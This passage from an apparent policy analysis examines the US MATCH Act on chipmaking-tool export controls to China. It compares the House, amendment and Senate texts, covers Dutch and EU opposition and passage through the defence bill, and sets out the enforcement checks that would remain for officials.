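Beijing could also retaliate, for instance by reinstating the rare earth restrictions it suspended in the 2025 truce. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, perhaps weeks after Congress passes the new controls. Patel and colleagues warned in 2024 that China would respond severely to the harshest American option, which is to claim jurisdiction over any tool with American content. The ChinaTalk discussion suggests that a gradual restriction on scanners would be less likely to set off another rare earths crisis. This is plausible because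 a ban on new machines would leave China's existing plants running, but it is a judgement that the discussion does not test.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill in Congress, combines all three designs. It would put certain tools under country-wide control, cut off certain companies from all tools, and cut off any other Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced-node chips. Allies would get a deadline to do the same, after which the Commerce Department would extend American rules to their companies.

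Supporters introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in both chambers of Congress in April 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026; U.S. Senate, 2026). In June, Baumgartner, the House sponsor, offered a softer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

| | House bill, April | House amendment, June | Senate bill, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools under country-wide control | All immersion scanners, three kinds of etching and deposition tool, and most of class 3B993 | Two main classes of chipmaking and inspection tool, plus immersion scanners from class 3B993 | Much as in the House bill |
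| Companies cut off from all tools | SMIC, CXMT, Yangtze Memory, Huawei, Hua Hong, all Chinese toolmakers, and their affiliates and partners | SMIC, CXMT and Yangtze Memory, where US controls already applied on 1 January 2026, and Chinese toolmakers | As in the House bill |
| Licence policy for tools | Denial | Presumption of denial | Denial |
| Servicing at those companies' plants | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence | Licence, with a policy of denial |
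| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years | None |

The three kinds of etching and deposition tool are cryogenic etchers, cobalt deposition machines, and machines that cut or fill the vertical connections in stacked memory. All three texts exempt existing foreign-owned and foreign-run plants in China, such as Samsung's in Xian, from the country-wide controls.

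The House bill is the widest of the three. It covers immersion scanners "regardless of overlay", which would end the distinction between the NXT:1980i and its better successors. It also covers any plant that one of the named companies has ever owned, or that manufactures at its direction, so Huawei could not avoid the controls by selling its stake in a start-up. The June amendment no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, so their plants would be covered only if officials found advanced production there, much as they are now.

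The June amendment covers SMIC plants that US controls restricted "as of January 1, 2026", and that date could matter a great deal. The affiliates rule was under suspension that day, and SMIC's Lingang, Jingcheng and Xiqing companies were not on the Entity List. If SMIC counts as a single company, the amendment covers all three. If each subsidiary counts separately, it may cover none of them until officials show that those subsidiaries make advanced chips. The Senate text avoids this doubt by explicitly naming subsidiaries and affiliates.

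The texts also differ on what happens when an ally refuses. Under the Senate bill, Commerce must act against an ally's companies only after officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially harm US security. An administration that disliked the law could decline to certify either. Under the House versions, the controls apply unless officials certify that every ally has complied. The June amendment adds that nothing in it directs the government to adopt unilateral controls that allies do not match, which a reluctant administration might read as permission not to impose them.

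The deadlines give Chinese buyers time to stock up. At an ordinary pace of 90 scanners a year, they would receive about 37 in 150 days, 59 in 240 days and 74 in 300. They would probably order faster, as they did before the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect. If the president signed the law on 31 December 2026, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027 and the 240 days on 28 August.

### Dutch opposition and the defence bill

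The Dutch foreign minister told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that the government wanted to stop the bill. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML is based. The European trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that allies should discuss and agree export controls instead of having them imposed, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, which summarises a Politico report. A European official told Politico that the White House had replied that the bill was Congress's idea. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

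Amuse on X argues that Congress should leave the matter to that meeting, because if the law defined what counts as an equivalent control, the Dutch would know in advance which offers the president may accept. It says the first Trump administration stopped the sale of an EUV scanner by showing the Dutch an intelligence assessment. But that deal covered one machine for one customer, and years of talks since then have not ended sales of the NXT:1980i. A legal deadline might also help an American negotiator, who could blame Congress for the demand.

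The sponsors chose the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reproduced a report that the Senate's version would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. In August Semafor reported that the White House opposed them, while three conservative groups urged House leaders to keep them in. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the sponsors got the last lawmaker's approval they needed on 3 December, from the Senate Banking Committee chairman, Tim Scott.

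As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the MATCH Act in the final defence bill, but they had not published the text and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland's sources said that the three bills had changed little, except that toolmakers such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools rather than face an outright ban. The negotiators had not yet made their chosen deadline public. The Economist reports that allies would have eight months, which fits the 240 days in the June amendment.

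### What officials would still have to check

For new immersion scanners, the bill would remove most of the work of plant-by-plant review. BIS and the Dutch government would no longer need to determine how many exposures a 28 nm process takes, whether the buyer will really triple its output, or who owns the start-up across the street from a listed plant. They would refuse a licence for any scanner bound for a Chinese-owned plant. This would also simplify enforcement, because a scanner in a crate at Schiphol airport is far easier to find than one that has moved between two buildings in Shanghai.

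The bill would not restrict where the scanners already in China are kept or how they are used. SMIC could still move one, or send wafers to it over a bridge, and officials would still have to detect this through inspections, logs and sales records. These scanners would also become more valuable to a restricted plant once no more were coming, so the temptation to divert them would grow.

Ordinary etching, deposition and cleaning tools would mostly stay under plant and company rules. Officials would still have to establish whether a building makes advanced-node chips when the bill does not name the Chinese chipmaker, and trace the affiliates of companies it does name. The Senate text extends to any company with a joint venture, research agreement or technology transfer agreement with SMIC or Huawei. That would cover a front company that Huawei controls without owning shares, but only if someone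 finds the agreement, which two Chinese companies need not publish. Read literally, the clause would also cover the Chinese plant of a European chipmaker that shares a process with Hua Hong, even though the country-wide rules exempt existing foreign plants.

Those foreign-owned plants would keep receiving scanners, so BIS would still need to check that the tools stay in Xian, Nanjing or Dalian. It would also have to watch for changes of ownership, because a plant loses its exemption if a Chinese company buys it.

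Officials would also have to judge how well China can supply itself. Beyond the tools it names, the Senate text covers any tool that China does not make in sufficient volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Sufficient volume means 75 per cent of demand from China and the other countries of concern. If Chinese plants wanted 200 etchers of some type a year and Chinese companies could supply 140, the tool would be controlled. If they could supply 150, it would not be, provided advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be equally willing to use the Chinese machine. Chinese toolmakers have no reason to help American officials measure their output, and American toolmakers that want to keep selling would have an incentive to argue that their Chinese rivals have caught up.

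Servicing may matter more than any of this, because it affects the machines already installed. McGuire doubts that China could run its immersion scanners without ASML, and expects a cut-off in servicing to reduce the country's 7 nm capacity over time. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran, told the Economist that Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to build its own scanners, would probably take over the servicing. It could hire ASML's local staff, take machines apart and collect their data. Both could be right, since output could fall for a while and a Chinese competitor could still learn from the repairs.

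A licence requirement would give BIS more choice than a ban. BIS could refuse service at SMSC but allow it at a plant that makes only 28 nm chips, and it could require visiting engineers to record each scanner's serial number and location. This would give BIS a new source of information inside Chinese plants, but only while it kept approving some visits.
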